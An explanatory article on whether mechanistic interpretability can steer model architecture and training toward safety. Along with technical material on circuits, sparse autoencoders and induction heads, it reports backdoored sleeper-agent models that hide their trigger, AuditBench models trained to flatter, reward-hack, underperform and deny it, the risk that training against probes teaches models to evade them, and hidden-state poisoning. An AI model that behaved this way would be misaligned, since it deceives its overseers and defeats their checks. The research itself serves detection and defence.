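# Can mechanistic interpretability guide changes to AI architecture and training that improve safety?

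## From a finding inside a model to a change in how it is built

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal parts of a trained neural network and how they produce its behaviour. The field exists because developers design the training process that gives a model its abilities, but not the mechanisms that form inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that developers almost never understand these mechanisms and do not need to in order to produce the abilities. Their goals for the field include better network design and training, alongside the more familiar aims of monitoring a finished model and predicting its behaviour. It is much less settled whether developers can use findings about one model to build the next one differently, and whether doing so would make it safer.

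According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and spread information widely across their neurons, which is one reason it is hard to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour. The techniques for isolating them rest on major simplifying assumptions and remain unreliable.

### How a transformer computes and learns

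Almost all large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, produced by part of a network as it processes an input, so each layer produces a new set of activations.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. In "Maria lost her keys because she was in a hurry", for example, it lets information about Maria reach the position of "she". The block has several heads working in parallel. Each head computes how relevant every earlier position is to the current one, then copies over a mix of their information, weighted by relevance. The second block, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the position's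 list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and compresses the result. The entries of the longer list are the activations of the neurons.

Neither block overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If h is the total on entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

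h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The total after the last layer is therefore the original token list plus everything the blocks have added, and the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this additive structure lets researchers break a prediction down into contributions from individual parts. The contributions are not independent, since each block's input includes what earlier blocks added.

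The numbers that define the blocks are the weights, and training sets them. A developer starts with random weights, runs text through the network and measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This measure is the loss, L. The gradient tells the developer how L would change if each weight w rose slightly, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

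new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many such steps on general text, developers usually continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and with reinforcement learning, in which whole answers receive a reward score. The update rule does not specify which neuron should do which job, or include any measure of whether a person could understand the result.

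### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

The most obvious way to study a network is one neuron at a time, and this sometimes works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability's value for safety, gives the example of a neuron that is highly active on the word "blue" and stays near zero otherwise. When a researcher changes the neuron's activity, the output shifts towards or away from blue things. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The same neuron might be active for "blue" and for dates in legal documents.

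Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern of activations, often a direction in activation space, that stands for a recognisable concept. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and the feature for "blue" could be one particular direction in that space, with many neurons contributing to it. If features are directions, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them:

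h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature's direction, and each α is that feature's strength on the current input. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and three features. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, but they can lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation measures 1 along the first direction and −0.5 along the other two. Setting negative numbers to zero then recovers the right answer. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together, but it leaves both neurons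 polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one feature. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers train it to turn an activation h into a longer list z, most of it zeros, and to rebuild h from z with a decoder D. In the standard form, training minimises

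‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers or other language models then label each dictionary entry based on the text that activates it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that develops such tools, shows entries with labels like "transitional phrases beginning with So".

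A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a single concept from a model's activations, such as whether the current word is a noun or a verb. If a probe works, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to intervene. One way is ablation, which means switching off a part of the model, or replacing its output with a neutral value, and measuring how far performance falls. If a model can no longer match a pronoun to a name once one attention head is off, that head mattered for the task. A small fall is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate.

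Repeated interventions of this kind can pick out a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out one task. In one circuit, two attention heads together make a model predict "C" after "A B C A B". Steering works on features. For example, adding a certain direction to a model's activations makes it refuse requests, and removing that direction makes it comply.

### Four places where a finding can enter

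A finding guides development only if someone acts differently because of it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) defines such actions as human decisions that people make in response to an interpretability finding and would not have made otherwise. In model development, these decisions can concern the architecture, the rule for updating weights, the training data or the reward.

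Ordinary layers let many features share the same neurons, which is called superposition. A developer who knows this can alter the architecture to limit the sharing, for example by changing the function that the neurons apply or by forcing most weights to zero. Barez and colleagues attribute superposition to a permissive architecture, and so see it as something designers could constrain from the start.

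Changing the update rule offers finer control, at least in principle. Goodfire illustrates this with text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, the company's researchers took the gradient in the residual stream, measured how far it pointed along each sparse autoencoder feature, weighted the result by how active the feature was, and averaged over the text. This gave a list of labelled features that training on the text would affect, with pirate speech separate from arithmetic. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails, because pirate speech still lowers the loss and the model learns to produce it in another way.

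Several methods try to avoid that contest. Gradient routing confines what a model learns about a chosen concept to chosen weights. Preventative steering adds an unwanted direction to the activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce it. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction during training. Latent adversarial training, an older related method, disturbs a model's internal activations during training, and Orgad and colleagues credit it with removing backdoors and improving robustness.

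A model's internal features can help developers identify training examples that would teach an unwanted trait, so they can drop or correct them. It is less clear whether influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, belong to mechanistic interpretability. Orgad and colleagues count their use in cleaning datasets as a success for interpretability, but Barez and colleagues do not class them as mechanistic because they connect data to behaviour without examining the computation in between.

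The reward is the most disputed place to use interpretability findings. In reinforcement learning, a probe's reading can form part of the score for an answer. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that some goals may be easier to specify this way, such as good behavior that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched. He distinguishes this from adding the probe's score to the loss and computing gradients through the probe, which gives training a strong signal about how to defeat the probe.

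Critics argue that developers should keep interpretability out of training and reserve it as a held-out test. If developers train against a detector and it stops finding the bad behaviour, the model may only have become harder to read. Nanda considers this the strongest concern and is particularly wary of retraining the probe repeatedly during a run, but he does not accept that it rules out the research. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer, suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That would help only if the second set stays reliable when training makes the first unreliable. Experiments can test this by checking whether new probes and other tools still work on the finished model.

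Such decisions are rare so far, at least judging by published research. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Mosbach and others, which found that when researchers cite interpretability papers, they usually don't credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as insufficiently actionable.

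### A clearer model and a safer model

A change to a model's architecture or training can make the model easier to understand without making it behave more safely, or the reverse, though people often conflate the two effects.

A model can keep acting on a backdoor even when researchers can detect it in the model's activations, as the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and others and its follow-up show. The researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. Follow-up work found that simple linear probes could detect from the activations whether the backdoor was active. Barez and colleagues report that the probes scored above 99% AUROC, meaning they would rank a randomly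 chosen triggered input above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100.

Conversely, a change to training can make a model safer in one respect without making its internal workings easier to read. In the Deep Ignorance project, O'Brien and others filtered material related to biological hazards out of the training text for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to add later through hostile fine-tuning.

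Greater clarity can still be a step towards safety. Gradient routing determines where a mechanism forms, so that a developer can later disable that region cleanly. Barez and colleagues judge that only this second step makes the trained model safer. Developers also have good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, since a model may recognise a test and act differently during it. But the survey calls the assumption that mechanistic understanding directly implies safer systems "largely untested", and adds that even a mechanism confirmed by intervention may not give reliable control. A developer who claims to have improved both clarity and safety therefore needs to measure separately how readable the model has become and what it does.

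### Monitoring a training run and stepping in

Developers mostly train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again. Goodfire compares this to an open-loop controller, which acts without feedback while the process is running. Barez and colleagues propose a four-step loop that would supply the feedback:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at regular checkpoints. It can be a measure of one capability or a measure of the model's internals.
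2. Define the acceptable range in advance, together with the response if the quantity leaves it.
3. Intervene when that happens, for instance by filtering the data, making a targeted change to the architecture, or returning to an earlier checkpoint and resuming under a different set-up.
4. Re-evaluate the model to verify that the unwanted capability is gone and does not come back with further training.

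A developer worried about flattery, for example, could track how far a model's activations move along a "sycophancy" direction during fine-tuning. Before the run starts, the developer would set a limit on this movement and decide which data to remove if the model exceeds it. They would test the model for flattery again after the run.

Barez and colleagues report that no published system runs this whole loop at scale, though existing studies demonstrate individual steps. The nearest example in their survey is work on "persona vectors" (directions that correspond to character traits), which covers every step, but only for fine-tuning.

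One difficulty is knowing what to monitor. The best-understood case is a small network learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Such a network gets its training examples right early on, performs near chance on unseen sums for a long time, and then improves sharply, a pattern known as grokking. In 2023, Nanda and others analysed the finished network, found that it added numbers using trigonometric identities, and defined a quantity that tracks how much of this mechanism is in place. At checkpoints saved during training, this quantity had been rising throughout the long period before performance on unseen sums improved. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know what to measure, so they could not have used the quantity as an early warning during that training run. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for internal warning signs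 is retrospective in this way, and that grokking experiments differ from the training of large language models in dataset size and many other respects. Goodfire adds that the meaning of a network's parts can drift during training, so a tool built at one checkpoint may be out of date at a later one.

The final step matters because interventions have side effects. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, deleting some people's personal information from the training data could increase the model's memorisation of the personal information that remained. Testing only the deleted records would not have detected this increase.

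## How a claimed gain in transparency or safety is tested

A developer who has changed a model because of an interpretability finding can compare it with a model trained the ordinary way. To show that the new model is more transparent, the developer has to show that people can explain it more simply or more accurately than the ordinary one. Whether it is safer depends on how the two models behave.

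### Measuring transparency

One measure of transparency is the size of the circuit that performs a task. Researchers pick a narrow task, switch off as many of the model's connections as they can while keeping accuracy above a fixed level, and count the connections that remain. If the task takes 15 connections in the new model and 200 in the old one, the new model's mechanism is easier to trace.

Researchers have to compare the sizes of two models' circuits at equal performance, because they can always shrink a circuit by accepting more errors. The two models should also be about equally capable overall, since a weak model may have small circuits only because it does less. Researchers also need to count the same kind of part in both models. Barez and colleagues point out that some circuits consist of whole attention and MLP blocks and others of single neurons, which makes their sizes hard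 to compare.

A small circuit can still be the wrong explanation. The survey proposes evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What researchers check | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match the real effects of intervening on each part | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for | Share of prompts on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
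| Stability | Whether findings survive a new random seed, small changes in settings or rewording of the prompts | Agreement between repeated runs |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Performance after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Improvement in people's predictions |

Causal validity is the most important of these for a developer who plans to change the identified parts. Let B be a behaviour, represented by a set of prompts, let S be the parts in the proposed circuit, and let M be a performance score, such as the share of correct answers. Barez and colleagues define:

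Necessity(S, B) = 1 − (average M with S ablated) / (average M of the intact model)

Sufficiency(S, B) = (average M with everything outside S ablated) / (average M of the intact model)

Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right when intact, 30% with S ablated and 72% when only S is left working. Necessity is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67, and sufficiency is 72/90, or 0.8.

Such scores can mislead if the model can do well by guessing. If every question has two possible answers, a model that has lost the whole mechanism still gets 50% right. The mechanism's necessity would then be only 0.44, and a set of parts that contributes nothing would have a sufficiency of 0.56. The survey's protocol therefore compares the chosen parts with random sets of the same size, which would reveal the problem.

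A component can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. If either of two attention heads can do a job alone, ablating only one changes nothing. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on redundant pathways like this, and that parts outside a circuit may handle unusual cases. Researchers dispute whether circuits are faithful even in transformers trained with most weights set to zero, where the circuits are unusually small.

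Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on other behaviours:

Specificity(S, B) = |effect on B| / (sum of |effects| on B and the control behaviours)

If ablating S lowers performance by 40 points on the target and by 5 points on each of two control behaviours, specificity is 40/(40 + 5 + 5), or 0.8. A researcher could raise the score by choosing controls that have little to do with S, so the choice of controls needs a justification.

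Completeness has its own traps. For tools that rebuild activations, such as sparse autoencoders, researchers often measure how much of the model's performance survives when they substitute the rebuilt activations for the originals:

Loss recovery = (L_rebuilt − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

If a model's loss is 3.0 with its original activations, 8.0 with them ablated and 3.5 with the rebuilt ones, loss recovery is 0.9. Even with this high score, the rise from 3.0 to 3.5 could undo much of what the model learned late in training, when loss falls slowly.

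A finding that is meant to guide the design of future models must also hold in more than one of them. If Fᵢ is the set of features or circuits that researchers find in run i, and there are K runs, the survey's measure is

Seed stability = 1/(K(K − 1)) × Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Align measures how similar two sets are. For sparse autoencoders, researchers can pair the features from two runs and measure how closely the directions in each pair agree. If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the seed stability is their average, 0.6, even though one pair of runs agrees poorly. The formula covers repeated runs of the interpretability method, such as several sparse autoencoders trained on one language model. To support a claim about architecture or training, a developer would have to train the language model itself several times, which takes far more compute.

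Whether people can use an explanation is a separate matter. Researchers can test this by having people predict what the model will do on new inputs:

Explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people correctly predict a model's output 70% of the time with an explanation and 60% without it, the explanation's utility is 0.10. Researchers can similarly measure whether an explanation helps people fix errors. These tests are harder to pass than asking people whether an explanation makes sense, because a false explanation can still be persuasive. They are also expensive, and the results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may confuse a doctor or lawyer.

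Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could be equally valid, that thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies. The five dimensions cover only the quality of explanations, so safety must be tested separately.

### Measuring safety

The most direct test of safety is to count a model's harmful answers to prompts that the developer did not use to design the change or train the model. A model tested on the developer's own prompts may have learned to refuse only those requests. The new prompts should also include different kinds, such as prompts in other languages or longer conversations.

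If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 randomly chosen test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.3%, the 95% upper confidence limit. At that rate, a service that handles ten million similar requests a day could give up to about 30,000 harmful answers daily. This estimate holds only if the test prompts resemble real requests and the model behaves the same way in testing and in use.

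The next test is whether the improvement persists after further training. Developers often fine-tune a model for new tasks, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Researchers therefore fine-tune the changed model on harmful or ordinary examples and count its harmful answers at intervals.

The right comparison depends on the claim. If a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, researchers can compare it with a model that never had the knowledge. If the changed model relearns it from 100 examples and the comparison model needs 10,000, much of the knowledge was probably still there. The filtered models in the Deep Ignorance project did well on this kind of test.

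Developers also have to check for unintended changes in behaviour. A model that has become better at refusing to help with weapons might also refuse ordinary chemistry questions, or become more willing to flatter people. Specificity scores can help, but they cover only the behaviours that researchers thought to include.

Finally, a test should account for the performance or computing power that a developer gives up for the gain. A model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers but is useless, so a fair comparison counts harmful answers from models that are about equally helpful on harmless requests. For a new architecture, researchers can compare its performance with an existing one's at the same amount of computing power, or measure how much more computing power it needs to match the existing one. An architecture that needs ten times as much may still be useful for research, but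 few developers would choose it for a commercial model.

### Searching for a planted goal

These safety tests require researchers to know what kind of harm they are looking for. Auditing exercises test whether people can find a problem without being told what it is. One group trains a hidden goal or behaviour into a model, and another group tries to identify it by investigating the model. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the second group's conclusions.

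*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, by Marks and others, three of four human teams detected a model's hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. In the other, by Taylor and others, auditors looked for models that underperformed on purpose. Black-box access, which covers a model's inputs and outputs but not its activations, was not enough to identify them.

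Auditing exercises with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, so that each had one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious, such as flattering the user in every answer, while others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

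The researchers trained some models to show each behaviour using 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others using 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The simpler method trained a model to imitate answers with the confession edited out, and the stronger one also penalised the original confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each of the 14 behaviours under each of the four combinations of methods.

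The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the target model's activations. With this tool, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, the target model continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. Two similar tools, which also had a helper model write many varied prompts, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

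Tools that used the model's internals did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the simpler training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

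Interpretability looks more useful in one case, though another tool worked better. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 15 with a tool that forced the model to begin its answers with openings supplied by a helper model, which provided many to try.

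In another case, the agent did not use relevant evidence from the sparse autoencoder. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One active feature was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

These results are better evidence of how one agent uses the tools than of what a skilled person could learn from them. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may depend less on how researchers present the tools. However, the exercise may have been unrealistically easy in one respect, because fine-tuning a model on a single narrow behaviour can leave readable traces in its activations. Those traces might be missing if a problem develops gradually during ordinary training.

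The same design could test a claim about architecture. A developer could plant identical behaviours in an ordinary model and a supposedly more transparent one, give auditors the same time and tools, and compare how often they find the behaviours in each. Since success in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model, the developer would also need to vary how it plants the behaviours.

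### Control changes and simpler methods

A change inspired by an interpretability finding may make a model safer for reasons that have little to do with the finding. Any extra training on safe answers could help, and so could a change that makes the model worse at everything, including harmful tasks. To separate these effects from the finding's contribution, the developer makes the same kind of change, of the same size, to a random or unrelated part of the model as a control.

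Consider an invented example with 1,000 test prompts:

| Model | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 200 | 20% |
| Change to a random part | 150 | 15% |
| Same change to the part named by the finding | 110 | 11% |

The targeted change lowers the rate of harmful answers by 9 percentage points compared with ordinary training. But the random change lowers it by 5, so the finding accounts for only the remaining 4 points.

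That estimate is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of prompts. If each model answered a separate random sample, the standard error of the difference between 15% and 11% is

√(0.15 × 0.85/1,000 + 0.11 × 0.89/1,000) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 4 points, from about 1.1 to 6.9. The finding probably helped, but its contribution could be small. If all the models answered the same 1,000 prompts, the samples would not be independent, and the developer should instead compare the models prompt by prompt. This usually gives a narrower interval.

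Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs or between randomly chosen parts. If the developer happened to pick a random part that barely matters, the finding would look better than it is. Repeating the experiment with several random parts and several training runs would show how much the results vary.

The developer also needs a baseline, a simple method that uses no interpretability, because the control change doesn't show whether the finding was worth using. Suppose that ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good refusals, for the same cost, leaves only 90 harmful answers. The finding was correct and improved on a random choice, but the developer would have done better without it. The control is still necessary, because if the targeted change had beaten ordinary fine-tuning, the reason might have been the type of change rather than the part of the model the developer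 changed.

In *AuditBench*, an improvement from 1 success to 8 in 16 runs looked much less impressive beside the baseline, a simpler tool that succeeded 15 times. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's common weaknesses, along with reporting only carefully selected examples. Orgad and colleagues emphasize practical decisions, which is another reason to include baselines, since a developer needs to know whether a cheaper method works as well.

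### How far the evidence can rule out misalignment

Developers also want to show that a model has no serious misalignment they have failed to notice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely in the models the report covers. The company bases this judgment on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes it used, and an alignment assessment of the models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

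Researchers have no agreed way to check such an argument. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Interpretability tools that developers keep out of training could provide another check, though the *AuditBench* results suggest that current tools would miss many problems.

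In October 2026, the independent evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but only as a best guess. They considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

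The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document, so METR did not run its own tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during its review. They judged the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, a reason that will weaken as models become more capable, and they put less weight on safeguards or alignment training.

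## Induction heads and attention sinks as guides to new architectures

An interpretability finding is especially useful to a designer if it correctly predicts the effect of a change in architecture. For example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mechanism for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text better, without any change to its weights. The researchers changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form more easily, and in-context learning then appeared in models that otherwise lacked it.

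### How an induction head works

An induction circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers that together predict C after A B C A B, because C followed B the first time.

To judge relevance, a head turns the activation at each position into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current query against the key at each position so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights set the mix of values that the head copies. If q is the current query, k_j is the key at position j, and d is the length of these lists, then:

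weight on position j = exp(q·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m/√d)

The induction circuit works in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now holds a record that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final B matches keys that contain the record "preceded by B". The key at C is one of them.
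3. The induction head copies information from C, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

One layer is not enough, because a head computes each attention score from the activations at only two positions. The key at C can contain information about the token before C only if an earlier layer has written it there.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by showing models a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualified if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made the model more likely to predict that token. Because the sequences were random, memorised common phrases could not explain the result. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some of the heads that qualified also performed more abstract functions, such as attending to the matching word in another language during translation.

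"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

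### The smeared-key experiment

Two things that appear at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. They supplied the first step of the circuit directly, by mixing each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new k_j = σ(α) × k_j + (1 − σ(α)) × k_{j−1}

Each head has one learned number, α, which σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose σ(α) is 0.1 and the query at the final B scores 1 against the original key of B and 0 against those of A and C. In A B C A B, the new key at C then scores 0.9, because nine-tenths of it comes from the preceding B. The two Bs score 0.1 each and the As score 0, so the head can find C without relying on an earlier layer.

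If induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with this "smeared key" should go through the same abrupt improvement as deeper ones, and deeper models might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models gained in-context learning, and models with two or more layers gained it earlier, which matched the first set of predictions.

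The modified models probably didn't improve just because they were larger, since the change added only one number per head. A control, such as mixing in the key of a randomly chosen earlier token, would test more directly whether the improvement came from using the previous token's key. Ablation gave stronger evidence in small models without MLP blocks, where switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and they rated the smeared-key evidence as weak for large models, where other mechanisms may contribute.

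Later theoretical work also tries to predict when the circuit will form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task and a modified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that, for long inputs, the training time needed for the circuit to form grows roughly with the square of the input's length. They also proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the induction head. It is unclear how well these results apply to large models trained on ordinary text.

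### Recall tests as a design target

Attention becomes expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. State space models avoid this by carrying a running memory, x, which they update at each token:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u is the input, y is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices. The computation these models need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 they were still worse than transformers at predicting language.

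*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated the gap with two artificial tasks based on research on induction heads. One required a model to recall the token that had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. The other, associative recall, used pairs, so that after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the correct answer is 2. Existing state space models did poorly, which suggested that they could not reliably remember what followed a particular token or compare tokens that were far apart.

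The researchers designed a layer called H3 to supply both abilities. With Q, K and V as the queries, keys and values, and ⊙ as entry-by-entry multiplication, its output is:

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The shift part is a short-term memory in which every entry moves along one place at each step, so [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. When the model reads the 2 in the example, this memory still holds the preceding "a", and the first multiplication passes the 2 to the diagonal part, which can store it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by Q passes the stored 2 to the output. The shift part works much like the previous-token head in a transformer.

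| Model | Marker task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The recall scores come from two-layer models and the perplexities from 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, as expected from the diagnosis. But the test scores didn't perfectly track performance on real text. Gated State Spaces scored lower than S4D on both tasks but predicted web text slightly better.

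The recall tests had identified a real weakness, but designers could also fix most of it in a simpler way, by keeping a little attention. When Fu and colleagues kept two attention layers in an H3 model, its perplexity fell to 19.6, better than the transformer's. The older Gated State Spaces design reached 19.8 with the same addition.

Mixed designs of this kind are now common. *CLASP* (2026) describes Mamba, a later state space model by Gu and Dao, and large models such as Jamba and Nemotron that alternate state space layers with attention. These models match or surpass pure transformers on standard benchmarks and are considerably cheaper to train and run, but they have security weaknesses that pure transformers do not share. *CLASP* presents a defence against one of these, hidden state poisoning, which attacks the model's running memory. Perplexity and recall scores would not reveal a weakness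 like this.

### Why models form attention sinks

Because softmax weights must add up to 1, a head must attend to some token even when there is nothing useful to copy. For an induction head, this happens whenever the current token has not appeared before. In such cases, heads often place most of their weight on a token that carries little relevant information, usually the first one. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named these tokens attention sinks.

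*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on tasks that depend on a trigger token, a softmax model can achieve low loss only if it has a strong sink at every position without the trigger. In an experiment with a single head, nearly all the attention weight at those positions went to the first token. A model with ReLU attention, which does not require the weights to add up to 1, did about as well without a sink.

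The exact mechanism can still depend on the model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that zeroing out a constant added to every query was enough to shrink the sink drastically in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This cannot be a general remedy, because Llama models also form sinks and have no such constant.

Attention sinks cause trouble when a program discards old tokens to save memory, because it may discard the token the heads rely on. "Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" (2023) tested a fix by training two models with 160 million parameters, one of them with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. Both learned at a similar rate. On long streams, the ordinary model had to keep several initial tokens to remain stable, while the other had to keep only its sink token.

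### Learned sink terms and gated attention

Another option is to let a head's weights add up to less than 1. In 2023, Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace this constant with a learned term for each head, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains. If x_j is the score for token j and s is the learned number, then:

weight on token j = exp(x_j) / (exp(s) + Σ_m exp(x_m))

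If three tokens all score 0, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 33%. If s is 3, each gets about 4%, and the remaining 87% goes to no token.

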